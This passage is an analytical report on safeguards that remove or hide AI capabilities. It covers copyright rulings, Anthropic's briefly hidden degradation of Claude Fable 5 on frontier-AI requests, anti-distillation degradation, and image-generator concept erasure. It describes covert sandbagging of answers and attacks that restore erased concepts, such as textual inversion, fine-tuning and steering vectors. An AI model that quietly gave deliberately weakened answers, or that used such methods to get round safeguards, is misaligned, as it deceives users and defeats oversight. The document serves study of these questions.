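By the court's standard, swapping one word in ten would be a poor defence, since the altered Austen sentence is still easy to recognise. The court also treated the lyrics memorised in the model as a reproduction in their own right. German law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers preparing training data, not training the model, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

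The Munich court took a similar view in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the music generator Suno. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store a picture or song while discarding some detail, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. By that comparison, output that differs slightly from the original is still a copy.

If the reasoning survives the appeal, a developer would still have a legal problem in Germany even with a filter that made every lyric unrecognisable, because the copy in the weights would remain. The filter would make that copy harder to prove, however, since GEMA relied on what ChatGPT wrote in reply to simple prompts. A filter may help more directly in the United States. Liu and colleagues point out that the Copyright Office took the view in May 2025 that effective safeguards against infringing output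 make the amount a developer copied for training weigh less heavily against a fair use defence.

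## Claude Fable 5 and the hidden weakening of answers about AI development

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that would make it less useful for building advanced language models, without telling the user. The safeguards depended on users not noticing. A programmer who asks for help with training a language model and gets a mediocre plan usually has nothing to compare it with, unlike a reader who knows a novel and can spot the words that a copyright filter has swapped. Within about two days, after an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

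### What the first system card announced

Anthropic described the safeguards in section 1.5 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its tests and risks. Anthropic has since rewritten that section, but programmer and blogger Simon Willison copied part of the original on 10 June. The safeguards covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips.

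Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards for AI development "will not be visible to the user". They would limit answers through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). For cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), Fable 5 already fell back openly to a weaker model. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted more of the passage, where Anthropic said it expected the model to behave much as usual otherwise and "still respond helpfully".

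Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest a heavy effect on those organisations. If each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, so at least 30% of the answers they received would be weakened. If each sent ten times the average, the share would still be at least 3%. The passage did not include a figure for how much worse the answers would be.

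Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still includes the reasons. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to ignore them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans do little.

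*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. Anthropic told Wired in a statement, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces that statement and a longer explanation from the company's developer account. From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice every time. Software that calls the model directly would receive a refusal with a reason.

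### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic never removed the skill. According to the system card, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. In the revised card, Anthropic also describes the hidden version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", so the change happened while the model was running. Because Anthropic's own account shows that the skill was masked, the relearning tests that researchers use on unlearned models would add nothing here.

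The card also contains some evidence of how strong the underlying skill was. In one test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves while passing every correctness check, averaged over about 30 attempts. Mythos 5 made training about 70 times faster and Opus 4.8 about 33 times faster. The task is far smaller than frontier development but uses related skills, and the difference in scores gives a rough idea of what a user loses by being moved to Opus 4.8.

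No comparable figure exists for Fable 5 under its hidden safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the hidden version was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged purely by the answers people got. He may be right in terms of how many people were affected. For those who were affected, it depends on whether a weakened Fable 5 would have given better answers than an unweakened Opus 4.8, and Anthropic published nothing that would settle this.

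The same test also shows how much a model's performance can drop without any safeguard. Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which made training about 51 times faster. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically made one round of further improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had the ability but used it less consistently. An engineer who got a similarly weak result from Fable 5 on its first day could not have known whether a habit like this or a safeguard had caused it.

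### The case for hiding a safeguard

When a safeguard is visible, users can see whether a request was flagged, and with enough attempts they can learn roughly where the limit lies. The developer then has to set a wider limit to keep the safeguard effective, which catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users this information, so its limit can stay close to the requests it is meant to catch. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding the safeguard, and added that visible safeguards take time to make robust, while hidden ones let it "ship quickly with very few false positives".

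Keeping the safeguard secret would probably have hindered rivals, but it would have hidden the weakening from everyone else at least as well. A large laboratory has more resources than a graduate student to study a model's answers systematically, but even the laboratory would find a modest drop hard to see if it had never had the full-strength answers. If a safeguard cut the success rate on some kind of task from 60% to 50%, a tester with access to both versions would need nearly 400 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Someone with access to only one version would have no baseline.

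Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, even though it regarded misuse there as potentially catastrophic. Its explanation suggests why. It had already run classifiers against harmful biological and chemical requests on all its recent frontier models, whereas the safeguards for AI development were new, and hiding them meant they didn't yet have to withstand probing. If that was the reason, Anthropic's case for secrecy was largely about when it could release the model.

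Later events fit this reading. When Anthropic reversed course, it warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false alarms while it improved its classifiers. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, AI development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, alongside biology and distillation, so the visible safeguard evidently did not have to stay crude for long. Anthropic gives no rates and compares the category only with its others, so the visible safeguard may still flag more innocent requests than the hidden one would have.

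Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for requests in those three categories even when the classifier stops them before the model produces any output. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of requests to map the limit has to pay for each one. A customer whose harmless request is wrongly flagged also has to pay, but can complain because the notice shows that the request was flagged.

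### What hiding costs the user

When Anthropic switched to visible fallback, it asked users to report requests that it had flagged by mistake, through a command in its programming tool, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form, and said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. Under the hidden version, users could not have reported these mistakes because they would not have known that their requests had been flagged. Anthropic could have checked a sample of flagged requests itself, particularly as it keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days. But a reviewer who reads a question about spreading training over many machines cannot easily tell whether it came from a competitor or a university course. And if the classifier had gradually begun to flag more requests than Anthropic intended, users would have noticed only that the model seemed to be getting worse.

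Hidden weakening also distorts measurements of a model's performance. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming through text commands, show how much a visible safeguard helps. Each model attempted each of 89 tasks five times. Mythos 5 averaged 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them.

That extra figure allows a rough estimate of where the points were lost. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on uninterrupted attempts, the whole 3.7-point gap came from the interrupted ones, which must have lost about $3.7 / 0.209 \approx 18$ points on average. That is more than three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the interrupted tasks, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over work that another model has begun. Chance could also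 account for a good part of a 3.7-point gap on 445 attempts per model.

If the weakening had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the 84.3% and naturally concluded that Fable 5 is a slightly worse programmer than Mythos 5. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that visible switching lets people who compare models distinguish the limits of a model's ability from its maker's policy.

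A less obvious risk is to experiments that use the model as an assistant. A researcher might ask Fable 5 to program two methods of training a small network, in order to compare them. If the second request happens to resemble frontier development, the model might return code that works but is poorly tuned. The first method would then win, and the researcher might publish it as the better one when the difference came from Anthropic's classifier flagging the second request. Repeating the experiment with the same assistant would probably give the same result.

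The loss of trust can also spread well beyond the people whose answers are weakened. Suppose that Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5% of ordinary requests and that every weakened answer is poor. Among 10,000 typical requests, 3 would be weakened and about 500 would go badly anyway, so fewer than 1% of the poor answers would be deliberate. In an organisation where 30% of requests were weakened, about 90% of the poor answers would be deliberate. A user who doesn't know how the classifier labels their work can't tell which of these situations they are in, and has some reason to suspect every disappointing answer about machine learning.

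Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, mocked the result in a post that Goldman quotes, imagining the model apologising to an Alzheimer's researcher for "becoming a bit dumb" whenever the work turned to AI. Earlier in the year, many developers had also complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse.

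Mowshowitz was otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic but thought the spread of suspicion was decisive. If 0.03% of requests are weakened but people worry about 3% of them, he argued, the worry does more damage than the weakening. An open fallback that caught ten times as many requests would be less disruptive, because the worst outcome would be a labelled answer from Opus 4.8, which is a good model. The numbers are guesses, but the argument holds as long as the worry affects many more people than the safeguard does, and the reaction in June suggests that it did.

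The best argument on the other side, which Mowshowitz also made, is that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users don't see, for instance to keep them from being sexual or violent, so the dispute is about degree. This is a fair point, but a model that generally avoids violent scenes does so for everyone who asks for one, and those users can compare their results. Fable 5's classifier was supposed to pick out a small group of users by the purpose of their work, and the weakened answers were meant to pass for the model's normal ones.

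Anthropic disclosed the policy, which is why people could object to it, but it did not tell users when an answer was being weakened. Critics also complained that the disclosure was buried deep in a very long document. The general disclosure may even have made users more suspicious, since Anthropic had told them all that some answers were deliberately poor but not which ones.

Several critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Willison would also have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. Notifying users when the restriction applies does not address that objection. Nathan Lambert, who works on open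 models and was among the angriest critics of the hidden safeguards, was more accepting of visible ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to put visible filters on biology and cybersecurity, though he found them frustrating.

### Anthropic's own standards for Claude

The hidden safeguards were in tension with what Anthropic asks of the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its rule that if Claude decides to help with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and should avoid "deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should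 be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

Read literally, the rule covers what Claude decides to do, whereas Anthropic's safeguards acted on the model from outside. A model whose activations someone has shifted may be doing the best it can in that state. Prompt modification is harder to excuse this way, because if the added text told Claude to hold back without mentioning it, Claude would have to break the rule to comply. Anthropic did not publish the wording, so it is impossible to say whether this would have happened. The distinction makes little difference to users, who in either case get a deliberately worse answer that looks like a full effort.

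The hidden safeguards were similarly in tension with one of the risks Anthropic itself lists (system card, section 2.4.3.1), which is that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies because of some flaw in its values. Anthropic thinks this unlikely. It counts the safeguards on AI development as a moderate mitigating factor, because they give other frontier developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. After the change, Anthropic deleted the section's footnote about the alignment of models running under the hidden safeguards, as no longer relevant. It also deleted the word "further", which had marked these safeguards as different in kind from the rest.

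As a weaker protection, the section relies on companies that use Claude to notice trouble, for example when Claude acts clumsily or inexplicably. Hidden safeguards would have weakened this protection. An engineer who noticed that Claude kept writing strangely poor training code could have blamed Anthropic's policy and not investigated, even if the cause was the flaw that Anthropic wanted people to catch.

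According to section 7.6 of the card, prototypes of the earlier version initially caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The pattern resembled "answer thrashing", which Anthropic had documented in an earlier model. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and activations, and found no more of them with the launched version than in the unmodified model. Anthropic discusses this as a question of model welfare, but the prototypes also show that an intervention aimed at one skill can disrupt reasoning more broadly until its developers tune it.

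Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. According to the card, Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the hidden version, though it still expresses some concerns about the fallback. It is hard to know how to interpret such statements. In its other welfare interviews, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against evidence from its internal states.

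### How the safeguards work now

Anthropic still restricts help with AI development, but openly. On Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, the restriction covers a narrow set of tasks such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card, describes the two as one model with classifiers added to the Fable version, as with the previous pair. The model therefore still has the skill, but the classifiers block its use. Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and falls back to Opus 5, which has no such classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the newest model, but the page is a product summary, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped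 the others.

In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers the flagged request in the same conversation. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name, and the model stays selected until the user switches back. Software that calls a model directly gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's own words are harmless.

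Even when it is labelled, a fallback is still a worse answer given in place of a refusal. In *A PDF Picked My Model*, Kaplan (2026) describes asking for Fable and getting Opus because of a PDF of undergraduate biology. Kaplan argues that this can be worse than a refusal, because a refusal stops the work, whereas Claude Code carries on with a model the user did not choose. The objection is strongest for long automated tasks, where nobody may be watching when the notice appears. The Terminal-Bench figures are uncertain, but they are weak evidence that switching models halfway through a task can hurt the result. Users can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, but switching is on by default, so they have to know about the setting first.

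Most people rarely encounter these safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, a figure that covers all the visible safeguards. Researchers in biology or chip design will encounter them much more often than the average customer.

### Worse answers as a defence against copying

In February 2026, Google said that it uses degradation for a related purpose, to worsen the performance of models trained on output copied from its Gemini models. The copier sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model, known as the student, to imitate them. A developer who suspects this can refuse to answer, or try to give answers that are of little use for training, hoping that the student turns out worse than the copier expected.

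The copier is more likely to notice degraded answers than the programmer who asked Fable 5 for help, because anyone who trains a student model will test it. If the student fails to improve, the copier can suspect the data, even without knowing which answers are to blame. Changing approach may then recover some of what was lost, so a defence that works at first may fail after repeated attempts. Degraded answers could also reach honest customers whose heavy, repetitive use looks like copying, and these customers would be no better placed to complain than Fable 5's users were in June.

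Anthropic handles the same threat more bluntly on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where classifiers block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without passing the request to a weaker model. Anyone trying to copy the model learns immediately that the attempt has failed, but gets nothing to train on.

Either approach leaves the original model as capable as before. But the student model is trained on the worse answers, so it may never learn the skill the copier wanted if the defence works. This is an unusual case where worse answers could prevent a model from having an ability, rather than just hide it.

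## Image generators edited to lose a concept

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen object, artist's style or logo. Most methods edit the model's weights, so a method's design alone doesn't show whether the ability is gone. Researchers have mainly tested these methods on versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and have brought many erased concepts back.

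### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of small steps, often 50. During training, the network received pictures with noise added and learned to predict that noise. To draw something new, it predicts the noise in its unfinished picture, the software subtracts part of the prediction, and the process repeats. The prompt reaches the network through layers called cross-attention. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

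$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1, often 7.5. The model predicts the noise as $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ without the prompt and $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$ with it. The difference in brackets makes the picture look more like the prompt, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the model follow the prompt more strongly.

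### Training a model to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used the same pair of predictions to teach a model to avoid a concept. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no pictures of it:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and train the other.
2. Have the copy in training begin to draw the concept, and stop it partway to get an unfinished picture.
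3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in that picture, once with the concept's name and once without.
4. Combine the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept, and adjust the other copy's weights so that its own prediction for the name moves towards the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 training steps. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in full:

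$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \big(u - \eta\,(v - u)\big)\big\|^2$$

The weights being trained are $\theta$, the frozen original weights are $\theta^*$, and $c$ is now the name of the concept. The frozen copy predicts the noise $u = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)$ without the name and $v = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)$ with it. The number $\eta$, usually 1, sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. The squared double bars sum the squared differences over all the numbers in the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures and steps.

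Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for one of those numbers without a prompt and 0.7 with "golf ball". With $\alpha = 7.5$, generation uses $0.5 + 7.5 \times 0.2 = 2.0$. ESD trains the prediction for "golf ball" towards $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. If this succeeds and the prediction without a prompt stays the same, generation uses $0.5 - 7.5 \times 0.2 = -1.0$. The prompt "golf ball" now lowers the number by 1.5 instead of raising it by 1.5, which steers the picture away from golf balls.

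Gandikota and colleagues derived the target from a statement of what they wanted the edited model to draw:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

This makes a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. If two pictures were equally likely before, and one has a 90% chance of counting as a golf ball while the other has a 1% chance, then with $\eta = 1$ the second becomes 90 times as likely as the first. The network's noise predictions indicate how the logarithms of these probabilities change as the picture changes, although the network doesn't compute the probabilities themselves. By Bayes' theorem, the difference between the predictions with and without the name corresponds to the change in $\log P(c \mid x)$, and subtracting $\eta$ times that difference gives the target in the loss.

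ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost some of their character. ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. The researchers recommended ESD-x for artists' styles and used ESD-u for objects. They also wrote that users could not bypass the erasure even with access to the weights, which would make an edited model safe to publish.

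### Mapping a concept to a substitute

ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it, while other methods choose the replacement. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes one of these, Concept Ablation, as fine-tuning the cross-attention weights until the erased prompt gives the same prediction as a substitute prompt. For example, a developer might make "a Van Gogh painting" behave like "a painting".

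Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training loop. Cross-attention multiplies the vector for each word in the prompt by matrices of weights, and UCE calculates new matrices directly. In simplified form, it replaces the original matrix $W_0$ with the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{e}\|W e - W_0 s_e\|^2 + \sum_{k}\|W k - W_0 k\|^2$$

where $e$ runs over the vectors of erased words, $s_e$ is the vector of the substitute for $e$, and $k$ runs over words that should keep their effect. The rest of the network then receives "car" when the user types "BMW". This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it is quick. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts, measured an average of 47 seconds to erase an object with UCE and 839 seconds with ESD. A third method, MACE, combines a direct edit of this kind with LoRA fine-tuning.

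The choice of substitute also affects how much the edit damages other concepts. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue against using one generic substitute, such as an empty prompt, for every erased concept. Their method picks a substitute to suit each one and preserved other concepts better in their experiments.

### What the user gets

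An edited generator still draws something for every prompt instead of refusing, and nothing in the picture identifies it as a replacement. When the edit removes an artist's style, the picture usually keeps its subject and composition. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that a sixth picture was by the same person. Imitations from the unedited Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). After the model was edited with ESD-x, the average was 1.12.

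An erased object may turn into something else or lose only its most typical features. Churches lost their crosses and parachutes lost their ribs, but the buildings and canopies remained. A classifier still recognised 54% of the church images as churches, down from 74%. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models still drew couch-like and bear-like objects after "couch", "teddy bear" and related concepts were erased. A missing cross is easy to notice, but someone who asks for a tench, a freshwater fish also on Gandikota and colleagues' list, could easily accept a picture of a different fish.

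Concepts close to the erased one also get worse. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn harmed the other objects more than average, lowering accuracy on them from 75.8% to 49.4%.

Wei and colleagues tested concepts similar to the erased one separately from random ones. The unedited model drew both kinds of object correctly about 94% of the time. After editing with MACE, the figure was 92% for random objects and 79% for similar ones, such as a motorbike when the erased object was a bicycle. For artistic styles, ESD reduced the share of correct pictures in similar styles from 69% to 20%, while MACE reduced it to 58% and erased the named style almost as well as ESD did.

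It isn't obvious how much of this counts as damage. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask whether a model that has lost Van Gogh should also lose Edvard Munch, whose style is related. One way to answer would be to train a control model without Van Gogh's work and test how well it can paint like Munch. But the loss of the motorbike is plainly damage, because a model can learn what a motorbike looks like without pictures of bicycles.

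### Erasing logos

Logos are harder to erase cleanly than objects or styles because they take up a small part of the picture and the user usually wants to keep the rest. *LU-500* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,584 prompts for the logos of the world's 500 largest companies. About half name the logo, and the others describe a scene where it would naturally appear, such as a desk with a MacBook.

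Li and colleagues first tested three methods that steer image generation without changing the model's weights. Simple logos such as Apple's often came out blurred, resized or deformed. Coca-Cola's and Disney's lettering could turn into illegible shapes that resembled text. Such steering could therefore have produced the jumbled Disney logo in Bing, but this is not evidence that Microsoft used it.

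Stronger steering changed the whole picture as well as the logo. For prompts that named the logo, Li and colleagues compared pictures before and after the intervention on a scale where 1 means identical. As they turned one method, Safe Latent Diffusion, from its mildest setting to its strongest, similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.60 for the logo and from 0.94 to 0.75 for the whole picture. ESD, which they tested on an older version of Stable Diffusion with the scene prompts, did worse, changing the whole picture (0.72 similarity) more than the logo area (0.89).

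Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, tried to remove 12 brands from three image generators without removing the product. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the brand was still recognisable and how much of the original picture survived. Their best result came from UCE on Stable Diffusion XL, which cut the share of pictures with a recognisable brand from 54% to 32%, with an average similarity to the original of 66%. ESD-u on the same generator left no recognisable brands but scored zero for similarity.

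Their success score is the average of similarity and the share of pictures without the brand. UCE scored highest, at 67%. But the same generator would score about 73% unedited, assuming that a picture compared with itself gets full marks for similarity. In every case they tested, editing the model lowered similarity by more points than it raised the share of pictures without the brand.

Removing a logo may not remove the brand. Malarz and colleagues digitally painted out the badge in 99 pictures of BMWs, and a vision-language model still identified all 99, apparently from features such as the grille. This result may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, since it also reported brands in about a fifth of unbranded pictures. The problem is more pressing with newer generators, which draw brands more accurately. The brand was recognisable in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75%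 of those from version 3.5.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

The simplest way to get around an erasure is to describe the thing without naming it. In their prompts, Wei and colleagues described a dog as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and other objects similarly. MACE reduced the share of pictures containing the object from 94% to 1% when the prompt named it, but only from 77% to 30% when the prompt described it at length. For logos, UCE reduced the share from 43% to 6% with names, but only from 16% to 12% with long descriptions. False positives from the logo detector could account for part of that 12%, but the results suggest that these edits act mainly on the name.

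An attacker can also search for an input that makes an edited model produce the erased concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) did this against seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. A classifier's average accuracy at finding the erased object in the images rose from 10% to 58%. For artists' styles, people's average rating of how closely the images resembled the erased style rose from 1.3 to 3.7 out of 5. These results were strong evidence that editing a model did not make it safe to publish.

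Lu and colleagues suggested that erasure methods work in two ways. The first, which they call guidance-based avoidance, masks the concept by interfering with how the prompt guides the picture, and the model's knowledge of the concept may stay intact. The second, destruction-based removal, is closer to actual removal. The prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the edit has made pictures of it so unlikely that the model produces something similar instead.

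They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. One test used textual inversion, which adjusts the numbers that represent a made-up word until the word produces the concept, without changing the model's weights. In another, the unedited model ran the first ten of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept for four of the seven methods, and how often the models drew unrelated concepts correctly.

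| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All four methods seem to work when tested only with ordinary prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE and ESD work by avoidance, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, works by destruction. The pictures that replaced the concept also fit this division. As the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while ESD produced a wider variety of pictures.

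Some methods don't clearly belong to either group, because a method that withstands one attack may fail against another. STEREO, which is designed to withstand adversarial prompts, allowed only 6% recovery of the erased concept under textual inversion, but 21% when the model was given part of a picture to complete. Another method, which subtracts a direction from the weights, also resisted textual inversion, but the edited model could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

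Some of the recovery shown in the table may come from the tests themselves. Textual inversion was invented to teach a model new subjects from a handful of pictures, so it might produce a concept that the model had never learned. The picture-completion test starts the model with an image that already contains part of the concept. Lu and colleagues did not run the tests on a model that had never been trained on the concept, which would have shown how much of the recovery came from the tests. Gradient ascent's good results are also ambiguous. Its edited model draws unrelated things correctly only 52% of the time, so it may fail to bring back the concept partly because it has become worse at drawing in general.

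### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this could accidentally bring back erased concepts. In one experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods. They then fine-tuned each model on random pictures of other objects and prompted it to generate the erased ones.

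In models edited with ESD, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased objects rose from 19% to 99%. With EraseDiff, another method based on fine-tuning, it rose from 0.2% to 99.5%. But with UCE it rose only from 2.3% to 3.0%, and with MACE it fell slightly, from 4.5% to 3.3%. Erased objects sometimes returned unrequested, as when a model edited to erase cars drew one when asked for an aeroplane.

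Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified, linear model of diffusion to explain why an erased concept returns after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the weights in certain directions, and if these overlap with the directions that the concept occupied, some of the concept can come back. They conclude that any overlap is enough, but their formula for the minimum effect supports a weaker claim. The minimum depends on the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least, so if even one direction has no overlap, the guaranteed effect is zero. The explanation may still be right, but the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

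UCE did best in this experiment and worst under Lu and colleagues' textual inversion. Both results make sense if UCE only changes what a word is linked to. Fine-tuning on pictures of other objects would do little to reconnect "ship" with ships. A made-up word doesn't depend on that link, so it could still draw on whatever the model retains of the concept. Resistance to harmless fine-tuning helps a developer who wants a lasting safeguard, but it doesn't show that the edit removed the concept.

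*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning aimed at the erased concept restored objects that ESD and UCE had erased, in high visual quality. Recovery depends on both the concept and the erasure method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls erased with ESD-u came back after fine-tuning on only 50 images, while Van Gogh's style, erased in the same way, needed more. The paper's explanation is that a style depends on many parts of the network together, while an object is more concentrated and needs fewer changes to restore. Van Gogh's style did not return at all after erasure with ESD-x. The paper attributes this to ESD-x changing only the cross-attention layers, whereas ESD-u changes the weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates.

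### The strongest methods and tests of 2026

The main candidates for the best erasure method of 2026 were tested separately on different concepts, so it is hard to choose between them. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that erasing one of ten everyday objects lowered accuracy on the other nine by only 0.01%. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports the best balance of erasure and preservation for artistic styles and branded characters in its own comparison.

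*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes the most promising design for actual removal. The method cuts the link between the text and the concept, as UCE does, and also shrinks weights in the self-attention layers, which help form visual patterns whether or not the prompt mentions them. This addresses the weakness that textual inversion exposed in UCE. The method is also based on the sensible premise that withstanding known attacks doesn't prove the concept is gone.

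Tests by other researchers are better evidence than a developer's own comparison, and two methods from 2026, SPEED and SDErasure, have been through a demanding one. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested them along with MACE, UCE and both versions of ESD. The test looks inside the model:

1. Run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene.
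2. Use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find 30 features that responded to the concept in the original model and respond less after the edit.
3. Build a steering vector from the original model's responses on those features.
4. Add it to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, and compare the results with those from equally many random features.

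The steering vector brought back objects in 21 of 23 combinations of object and method. After erasure with SPEED or SDErasure, the objects reappeared in 69% to 100% of pictures. Artistic styles returned in only 5 of 19 combinations, and all 5 involved the style of the pointillist Georges Seurat. Copyrighted characters and logos returned in 9 of 20. The ASICS logo returned in one of five cases, after erasure with UCE, and appeared in only 27% of those pictures.

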